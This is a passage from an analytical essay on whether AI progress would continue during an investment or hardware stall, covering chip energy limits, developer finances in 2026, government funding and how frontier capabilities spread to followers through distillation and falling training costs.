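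Chips also spend energy on moving data. Every wire holds a little electric charge, and the chip has to charge and discharge it to send a signal, which costs

wiring energy per operation = C × L × N × V²

where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires used and V the voltage. Smaller transistors barely change C, and modern chips contain kilometres of wire, so wiring has come to use more of the energy as transistors have improved. With wiring included, the central estimate falls to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, or 3 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits.

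The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that conventional chips stop improving before they are about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain over the H100, which was released in 2022, would take until the early 2040s.

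Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers hardware beyond conventional chips. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, one joule would then power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today. But this estimate leaves no margin for random errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think reliable storage needs one or two orders of magnitude more energy, which would reduce the remaining gain to about five orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how to build a chip that would achieve this.

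Even the Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at each step to work out the inputs from the outputs, so it doesn't have to erase any. Its circuits charge and discharge slowly and recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu leave such machines out of their estimate because they would require substantially redesigned hardware.

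### When electricity becomes the main cost

As long as the chip is the main expense, AI hardware can get much cheaper to use without getting any more energy-efficient. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. If it draws one kilowatt including cooling and runs constantly for five years, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $3,500 worth of electricity, only 12% of the combined cost of the chip and its power.

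This can't continue indefinitely. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, their owner would still pay for electricity, and a dollar would buy only about eight times as much calculation as it does now. Electricity becomes the larger cost once the chip cost per calculation has fallen about sevenfold relative to the energy cost per calculation. If the chip cost falls 1.4-fold a year, this takes six years if energy efficiency stays the same, but about 25 years if it keeps doubling every 2.7 years.

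The two limits together give a rough ceiling for conventional chips. Relative to the H100, a 200-fold gain in efficiency and an eightfold gain from free chips would multiply calculation per dollar by about 1,700. If calculation per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, it would reach that ceiling in 22 years. The real ceiling is lower because chips will never be free, though cheaper electricity would raise it.

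The same cost breakdown makes reversible computing unlikely to help soon. Its circuits save energy by charging slowly, so they do less work per second and a developer needs more of them for the same job. Buying more chips to save electricity is not worthwhile while the chip is 88% of the cost, and would become so only once electricity dominated the cost.

### The case that useful gains are nearly over

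Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware has almost no room left to improve. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, won't arrive, largely because computation is physical. A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with them, and the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help much less with moving data. He says it is easy to add arithmetic units to a chip, but they are useless if memory can't keep them supplied with data.

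By his account, graphics processors reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Based on his own research on precision, he thinks using fewer than 4 bits only trades memory against speed. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack still help, but he expects those improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

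Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives him some support. It fits a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of processing cores account for almost all of their improvement. If transistors can't shrink much below the size of an atom, the model predicts that performance will level off between 2027 and 2035. But the model leaves out the matrix circuits that do most AI work and the stacking of circuits in layers. The paper also cites a much more optimistic forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who expected the cost of computation to fall about a millionfold from its 2020 level before levelling off.

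Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show what the newest hardware could do. The two debated again on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed data movement and Fu stressed the waste that better software could remove.

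Fu's figures imply that software could make a training run at most five times as fast on the same chips. This would be valuable in a stall because it needs no new hardware, but it is another gain that developers can make only once. Low utilisation partly supports Dettmers's argument, since one reason chips sit idle is that they are waiting for memory.

The claim about 2018 is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Dettmers can answer that this figure measures peak performance, which he distrusts, and that Blackwell's gains came from the last features on his list. This answer depends on the list being complete. Similar features have kept the trend going for most of a decade, and even if each worked only once, that does not show that designers have run out of them. Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell,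 will provide better evidence than either side's theory, provided that someone measures real work per dollar instead of peak speed.

On this evidence, I would not expect price-performance to keep improving by 49% a year until 2040. But it would stop improving only if smaller transistors, better memory, cheaper production and lower margins all stopped contributing, and Dettmers's argument barely addresses the last two. He also doesn't think a hardware wall would stop all other progress. He warns that small companies with better methods might overtake those that own the most chips, which is premise 2.

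### Whether chip progress would survive a stall

Chip companies fund research from sales, and AI now accounts for a large part of those sales. Buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch's data. If that spending stopped growing, research budgets would probably stop growing too. By the logic of Jones's model, hardware would then keep improving but more slowly each year, as algorithms do when experimental compute is frozen.

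The years before the boom suggest that the effect might be modest. Epoch's figures imply that calculation per dollar rose about 13-fold between the P100 in 2016 and the H100 in early 2023, or roughly 44% a year. The rate since then has been similar, although AI companies were spending far less in the earlier period. Price-performance may not depend much on AI spending, or the industry may have needed a 15-fold rise in spending just to stay on trend. Data on two chips and three years of sales are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

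Progress would not stop immediately. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time to design a chip at about 18 months, so products already under development would keep appearing for a year or two. Buyers of phones, laptops and cars would also keep paying for smaller transistors. But high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and matrix circuits, which have recently produced more of the gains, depend much more on demand from AI.

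A collapse in spending would slow hardware progress more than a freeze would. According to 财联社, falling rents would squeeze the cloud companies' profits, the cloud companies would order fewer chips, and Nvidia would earn less. The bank Mizuho estimated that a fall of 4% to 13% in Nvidia's prices would reduce its earnings per share in the 2029 financial year by about 6% to 18%. Nvidia would then have less to spend on its next generation of chips. If price-performance gains slowed to between 1.1-fold and 1.2-fold a year as a result, it would take 13 to 24 years, instead of seven, before a fixed budget could buy ten times as much computation. Premise 3 would still be true if the factories survived, but the postponement would be much longer.

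### Surplus chips after a crash

In the short run, a crash would make computation cheaper. The owner of an idle chip has already paid for it, so any rent above the running cost is better than none. An H100 that draws one kilowatt uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour, while its rent in October 2026 was $2.74 an hour. If staff, buildings and networks brought the running cost to 50 cents an hour and rents fell to that level, the same budget would rent more than five times as many chips. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop half of the innovations he studied. Renting eight for a year would cost about $35,000, down from $192,000.

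Rents for AI hardware fell in November 2026, and they would fall further in a crash. Small clusters became cheaper first, and these are better suited to experiments than to the largest training runs. A crash would also force bankrupt developers and cloud companies to sell or rent out their large clusters, which a buyer with a new method could use immediately.

Such a surplus would shrink every year and, without new orders, be gone in about five years. The H100 still rented well at four years old, but that was during a shortage, and chips eventually fail or cost more to run than they are worth. Meanwhile, cheap old chips would compete with new ones and delay chipmakers' recovery. Researchers who still had funding would have several years of unusually cheap computation, then a period when chips were scarcer and had improved less than they would have under the old trend.

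## Whether companies and governments would keep paying for AI research

Cheap chips after a crash would help only if someone still paid researchers to use them. Premise 4 is that someone would keep paying, and its defenders usually point to the enormous rewards for building better AI. But companies spend money on AI for several reasons, and a crash would affect some of those reasons much more than others.

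### What the money is for

A law firm pays for a chatbot to check its contracts because this makes the checking cheaper. The chatbot's developer pays engineers to make it cheaper to run because the developer keeps the savings. An investor who puts $100 billion into data centres for a much larger system is betting that the system will do things worth far more than that. Using AI and making inexpensive improvements to it can bring returns within months, so companies can pay for both out of ordinary income. The investment in data centres would bring returns years later, if at all, so it depends on investors' confidence.

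If investors lost that confidence, the gambling would stop, but the law firm would save as much on its contracts as before. Efficiency research might even become more attractive, because a developer that can't raise money can still increase its profits by cutting the computation each answer takes, which is the kind of progress premise 2 is about.

The cause of the crash matters, though. If a war or a rise in interest rates frightened investors, AI would be as useful as before. But if customers had stopped paying because the products disappointed them, developers would also have less reason to improve them.

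### Who was paying in late 2026

The two leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have large revenues, but OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. The table takes OpenAI's results from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, and 金融界 (2026), *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, and Anthropic's from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

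| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's figures also leave out $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. With everything included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

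Investors cover OpenAI's losses and pay for the expansion of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

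Until recently, the cloud companies that build most of the data centres paid for them out of operating cash flow, the cash from their ordinary business. In mid-2025 the largest ones were spending a record 60% of it on data centres, chips and other capital projects, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (December 2025). By late October 2026, analysts expected the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow in each of the financial years 2026 to 2028, according to an S&P Global Market Intelligence report cited in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). The same report puts the five companies' capital spending at $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030.

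Five cloud companies are projected to spend $93.4 billion more cash than they generate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). That gap is small compared with planned spending, which averages $1.16 trillion a year, so the companies' own business still pays for most of the construction, and debt, new shares or savings have to cover the rest. An S&P executive warned in October that the companies may owe more for AI than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

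These companies are much less fragile than a developer that depends on investors' money. If they stopped pursuing larger systems and cancelled their planned data centres, they would have more spare cash than before, and a small part of it would pay for a great deal of research. It is less certain that shareholders would let them spend it that way.

### A research budget without investors

If OpenAI could raise no more money, it would have to cover its costs from revenue. In the third quarter its costs, excluding stock compensation, were $20.9 billion ($10 billion of revenue plus a $10.9 billion loss). If $6 billion of this went to serving and selling its products and the other $14.9 billion to research, then without investors research would get only the $4 billion a quarter of revenue left after product costs. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed split.

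| Assumed cost of serving and selling, per quarter | Research with investors | Research without investors | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $16.9 billion | $6 billion | 64% |
| $6 billion | $14.9 billion | $4 billion | 73% |
| $8 billion | $12.9 billion | $2 billion | 84% |

In the middle case, OpenAI would still have $16 billion a year for research. Epoch AI estimates that it was spending roughly $13 billion on all its compute in mid-2025. If experimental compute fell in proportion to the budget, it would drop to about 27% of its previous level. If l/b is again 0.95, the research equation implies that algorithmic progress would initially slow to between 29% of its previous speed (b = 1, l = 0.95) and 73% (b = 0.25, l = 0.24). Cheap surplus chips would partly offset the cut.

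The example assumes that revenue will not fall, but some of that revenue comes from the boom itself. Forlini (2026) points out in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, have invested in it and also buy its models. Start-ups that depend on investors' money buy AI too. If OpenAI's revenue and its commercial costs both halved, it would have $2 billion a quarter for research.

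Competition would push developers to spend their remaining money on better models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. A developer that stopped improving its models while its rivals continued could therefore lose most of its customers within a year. The pressure would be weaker if every developer stopped at once, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

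Anthropic could have paid for its third-quarter research without investors, but its spending commitments assume rapid growth. By the end of September it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2045. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before the share sale. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030 it owes an average of $116 billion a year. If revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year, the company would have to run down its savings and perhaps renegotiate its contracts.

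### Slower investment without a crash

In mid-2025 Epoch AI argued that investment would slow down even if nothing went wrong. The returns on a much larger system are uncertain, so investors prefer to increase spending about tenfold, see what the new system earns and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because larger projects need more time between planning and putting the resulting AI to work.

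| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

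On these estimates, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch's adjustment moves the date to about 2035, because the extra lead time adds up from one round to the next.

Epoch concedes that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years. A government determined to win a race could shorten other projects. Investors might also learn to predict returns from tests of a model, without waiting for sales.

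Investors have so far been less patient than this argument supposes. Anthropic signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of future capacity without waiting to see what each new data centre would earn. But its quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so investors were already seeing encouraging results from its existing capacity. These contracts don't refute the forecast of 2035, because chip factories still take years to build and commitments that run to 2045 don't amount to a trillion-dollar cluster.

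Long construction times would make a stall start more gradually and last longer. Data centres that were nearly finished when the money ran out would probably still open. But if investors returned ten years later, they might have to wait another four or five years for new factories before they could invest on the old scale.

### Whether governments would step in

Governments have reasons to pay for AI research even when it is not profitable. Armed forces want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, and neither the United States nor China wants the other to have better systems. Militaries that fear falling behind will pay for improvements that banks would not finance.

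Governments are unlikely to replace all the private money. The five cloud companies' planned spending of $1.16 trillion a year is more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States spent on its military in 2024. Research alone is far cheaper. The $16 billion a year left in the OpenAI example is less than 2% of that military budget, and five such programmes would cost about 8%. A government could therefore keep several leading research teams at work after a crash, but would find it very hard to keep building ever larger systems.

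A government that pays for AI may prefer to use it rather than develop it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that if AI is good enough to interest the American government, the armed forces will want it everywhere, and the chips that run it will not be available for research. If the United States kept those chips for research, China could stop developing AI, use its own chips to run the systems it already had, and be stronger in the meantime. Leicht also doubts that state control would make a laboratory more inventive. His point about chips depends on a shortage, which a crash would relieve, but his doubt about state control would still apply.

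China may be less exposed to a crash. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI into factories, logistics and public services, not on frontier models for their own sake. If she is right, China would still have reason to use AI and improve it cheaply even if American investors pulled out. American officials who saw Chinese research continuing would then have a reason to fund their own. But rivalry would give both governments much less reason to fund larger systems if they took the crash as proof that size no longer helped, because neither would fear that the other was about to build something decisive.

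### What a crash could destroy

A research team would be harder to shrink and later restore than the budget example implies. Many researchers take part of their pay in shares. If OpenAI's shares became almost worthless and its staff wanted cash instead, replacing the $2.6 billion of share pay would use about two thirds of the $4 billion left for research. People would leave, and much of what they know about running large experiments has never been written down. They would be hard to bring back together after ten years in other jobs.

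Leicht is less worried. In *Bubble Politics*, he expects a crash to lower the leading developers' valuations, restrict their access to compute and drive away some talent, but not to stop them. He writes that many researchers work there out of conviction and that investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction. Anthropic's accounts support this for a year or two. After that, the commitments depend on whether the companies that made them can still pay, and even researchers with strong convictions would need compute. A better reason for optimism is that the AI models themselves would survive, and those that can write code and run experiments would preserve some of the skill lost when a team scattered.

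AI research lost its funding in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s and recovered both times. Small groups kept working on neural networks after the second winter, and today's language models descend from their work, so the winters postponed progress rather than ending it. But two recoveries are not many to generalise from, and at that time a handful of academics could do leading research on ordinary computers.

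Investors can also stay away for a long time. The Nasdaq, the share index most associated with the dot-com boom, took fifteen years to regain its peak of March 2000. The internet kept improving throughout, partly because newcomers could buy up fibre-optic cable that lasted for decades, but AI chips do not last that long. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that newcomers with three-year-old chips could not challenge established companies that can afford the latest ones. Those newcomers could still do research, but if he is right, a second boom built on equipment left over from the first is less likely.

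A crash could also turn voters and officials against the field. The Bulletin reports that Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a collapse as severe as the dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth. Electricity customers might have to pay for power plants that are no longer needed. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko expects that another government bailout of the financial system would feed populist movements.

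Leicht explains how that anger could harm AI developers. They rely on officials for building permits, electricity, government contracts and favourable treatment under copyright law. Critics who lost earlier arguments about these would try again. He thinks a crash would threaten AI policy more than AI progress, because people who had predicted rapid progress, including those who warned about its dangers, would lose credibility. Such hostility could plausibly keep funding low for a decade. To keep it low permanently, the hostility would have to last after people had forgotten the losses, and in every country able to do the research.

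### What would show that the incentive had gone

Premise 4 could still be true if share prices fell or a wave of data centres were cancelled, since that would only show that investors had stopped betting on larger systems. Customers' behaviour could provide stronger evidence against it. If they stopped using AI even at a price that only covered the cost of running it, there would be little reason to develop it further. If they kept using it but no longer switched to better models, companies would have no commercial reason to improve it. Anthropic's revenue from new models, which is 80% of its total, would then fall sharply while its total revenue held steady.

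Governments might keep funding AI research for military use even after companies stopped paying for it. The clearest sign that demand had ended would be a period when chips were cheap and experienced researchers were looking for work, yet neither companies nor governments hired them to build better AI. One or two such years might only reflect a recession. If research spending fell for ten years in both the United States and China, even after their economies had recovered, it would be hard to maintain that someone will always pay for AI research.

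## How frontier capability spreads while the leaders stand still

Smaller companies, universities and other governments could keep approaching the leaders' level even if the leaders stopped advancing, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls over time. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and describes two effects of falling costs, which a stall would change in different ways.

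### The access effect and the performance effect

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a dollar buys more effective compute. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a capability is beyond everyone at first. As efficiency improves, a large company reaches it, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the large company has moved well past it because of the performance effect. If budgets stay constant, everyone advances and the order stays the same. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which has widened their lead.

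A stall in spending or compute removes that extra advantage. Leaders would still gain from better algorithms, though less than before, so followers would be chasing a slower target. The lead shrinks faster if the technology's performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains do almost nothing for the leader in such a field, but they still reduce the compute that followers need to catch up.

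*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The second number stays steady because the largest run keeps growing, which raises the threshold. If the largest run stopped growing, that threshold would be fixed, as 10²⁶ FLOP is, and more models would pass it each year.

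One scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) comes close to a stall. Investors are disappointed, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come near the frontier. The first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and in this scenario developers still train 61 of them by 2030, compared with 235 if past trends continue. But the scenario assumes that chips keep improving as before and that developers publish slightly more notable models every year, which might not happen after a crash.

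### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of how far followers lag cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Most of the models he lists were two to six months behind at release.

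Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only abilities useful for hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, with nine public ones.

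| What is compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American one, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average on Epoch's index since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cyber abilities (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
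| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks probably measure general ability better, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. All these figures may understate the lag, since the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

A lag in months partly reflects how fast the leaders are moving. The four-month lag Epoch reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Judging by past models, gaining 8 points takes roughly 3.4 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 1.9-fold a year, as it might under a frozen budget, followers would need almost two years to gain those 8 points. They would still reach the leaders' old level, but more slowly than today's figures suggest, unless they could copy what the leaders already knew.

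### Ways of copying the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of rapid copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal, even without the details.

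Leaders publish fewer details than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. A crash that put researchers out of work would therefore spread the leaders' methods if someone else hired them.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known loosely as distillation. It doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Epoch reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the copy is usually worse, especially if it's small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with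 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold.

During a boom, a model distilled from a stronger one soon goes out of date because the leaders have moved on. During a stall, the stronger model would stay near the frontier, and followers could keep collecting its answers for years. The leader could stop selling access to it, but a company that can no longer raise money needs the sales.

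Published or stolen weights save a follower the whole cost of training. Theft would become more attractive in a stall, since a stolen model would still be among the best several years later. Whether companies would keep publishing weights is less clear. Meta has reversed its position on this more than once, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. A crash could leave nobody willing to pay for new open models. Weights already published would remain available, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

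Followers need chips as well as methods. A crash would make second-hand chips cheap, and smugglers already get chips past export controls. Trade data suggest that they moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### The falling cost of running a model

A group that has a model's weights can use the model for the cost of running it, which is far less than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

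The cost of a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium until competitors arrive. In a stall, the leaders would reach few new levels and the existing ones would get older, so the slower rate would become typical.

Other ways of measuring show much smaller price falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled about 21,000 posted prices and found that, adjusted for model quality, they roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens per task to cancel out the lower price per token. The rate also depends on the benchmark. One study cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and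 3.2-fold on another.

Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant to someone who wants AI to do one specific thing it can already do, such as finding a flaw in a certain program. Going by Zhu's result, long, open-ended work may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

### The falling cost of training one

A group that wants to go beyond running existing models has to train new ones, and estimates of how fast training gets cheaper vary even more widely. The relevant rate for followers is catch-up efficiency, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls once someone has reached it. Followers' efficiency can improve faster than efficiency at the frontier because they can copy methods and distil models.

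Some estimates put catch-up efficiency gains at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on which models released between 2023 and 2025 reached each score with the least training compute. The result depends little on wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3, which critics say make their successors look unusually efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowers the top estimate only to 44-fold.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and reasoning models make up for less training compute by using more each time they run. The method is also erratic, since each line on the graph is based on a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that it sometimes produces rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. People on both sides of the dispute compared forecasts for the following year, and both considered a fall of about 13-fold quite likely. Neither forecast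 was about a stall, in which there would be few stronger models to learn from.

### A billion-dollar training run, repriced

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion when a stall begins. In a fast case, algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, the average that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, and hardware price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. The cost of repeating the run falls about fourfold a year, close to the rate at which the ImageNet classifier got cheaper. In a slow case, efficiency improves 24% a year, the rate that Patel and Han found for better recipes alone, and hardware price-performance improves 1.2-fold a year, so the cost falls about 1.5-fold a year.

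| Time since the stall began | Cost at the fast rate | Who could pay | Cost at the slow rate | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | Leading developers, large technology companies, rich governments | $1 billion | The same |
| 3 years | $16 million | Ordinary start-ups, research institutes | $300 million | Well-funded start-ups, many governments |
| 5 years | $1 million | University departments, wealthy individuals, some criminal groups | $130 million | Well-funded start-ups, national laboratories |
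| 10 years | $1,000 | Almost anyone | $17 million | Ordinary start-ups, research institutes |

The $1,000 figure is not believable, because it requires a millionfold fall in cost, with efficiency improving at a boom-time rate for ten years after the boom had ended. But even at the slow rate, the table shows the number of groups able to repeat the run growing from perhaps a few dozen to thousands.

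The prices also cover only the final run. If experiments take nine times as much compute as the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a group that had to rediscover the whole method would pay about ten times as much. After ten years at the slow rate, it would pay $170 million instead of $17 million. Leaked or published methods can therefore matter as much to a follower as several years of falling hardware prices.

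### What holds small developers back

Gundlach and colleagues think most past progress came from methods whose benefit grows with compute. Small developers gain less from these methods than large ones do, so the cost of repeating a large run may fall more slowly than one would expect from the leaders' own efficiency gains.

Followers also have far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Leaders also get ideas from others, by reading the academic literature and hiring researchers from small companies. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they bear the cost of research despite copying. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Epoch guesses that it narrows the gap without closing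 it.

China trails the United States in computing power partly because of chips. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Epoch expects export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years from April 2026, but is much less sure about what happens afterwards.

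Epoch's doubts are about whether followers can keep up with leaders who are still advancing. Interconnects likewise describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If the leaders stopped, followers would only have to reach a fixed level, and having less compute would delay them but not stop them. The developers with the most compute would still probably be the first to go beyond that level, because they could run the most experiments and, as Epoch points out, the most AI researchers.

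### More developers, and more time to prepare

As more groups reach the old frontier, more of them can search for the next advance. Suppose that during a stall, five leading developers each have a 1% chance per year of building dangerous AI, and fifty smaller groups each have a 0.1% chance. If these chances are independent, the smaller groups roughly double the total annual chance, from 4.9% to about 9.5%. The chances may not be independent, since every group could be stuck on the same missing idea. But the search would not end just because a few companies decided to stop, which supports premise 5.

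Agreements to stop would also become harder to reach and enforce. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, and that a long one may require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. Governments would have to keep lowering a limit on training compute to keep any given capability out of reach. They would have to halve it every eight months if algorithmic efficiency doubled that often, or about every three years if efficiency grew by 24% a year.

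A careful developer with a long lead can take time to test a system without letting a less careful rival overtake it. The developer would lose that freedom as followers caught up. It could still refuse to release a model it found uncontrollable, but Pilz and colleagues point out that others could eventually build the same thing. Leaders also hope to use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding security flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Near a capability ceiling, the leaders' models would be little better than the attackers', though the leaders could run many more copies.

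In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to almost everyone. Pilz and colleagues call a similar interval the "critical period". Society can use this time to repair software, restrict dangerous laboratory materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. A stall would probably lengthen it. If a capability first required a $1 billion training run and became widely available when the cost fell to $1 million, the interval would be five years at the fast rate and 17 at the slow one. Fewer new capabilities would appear in the meantime, so defenders could concentrate on those they already knew about.

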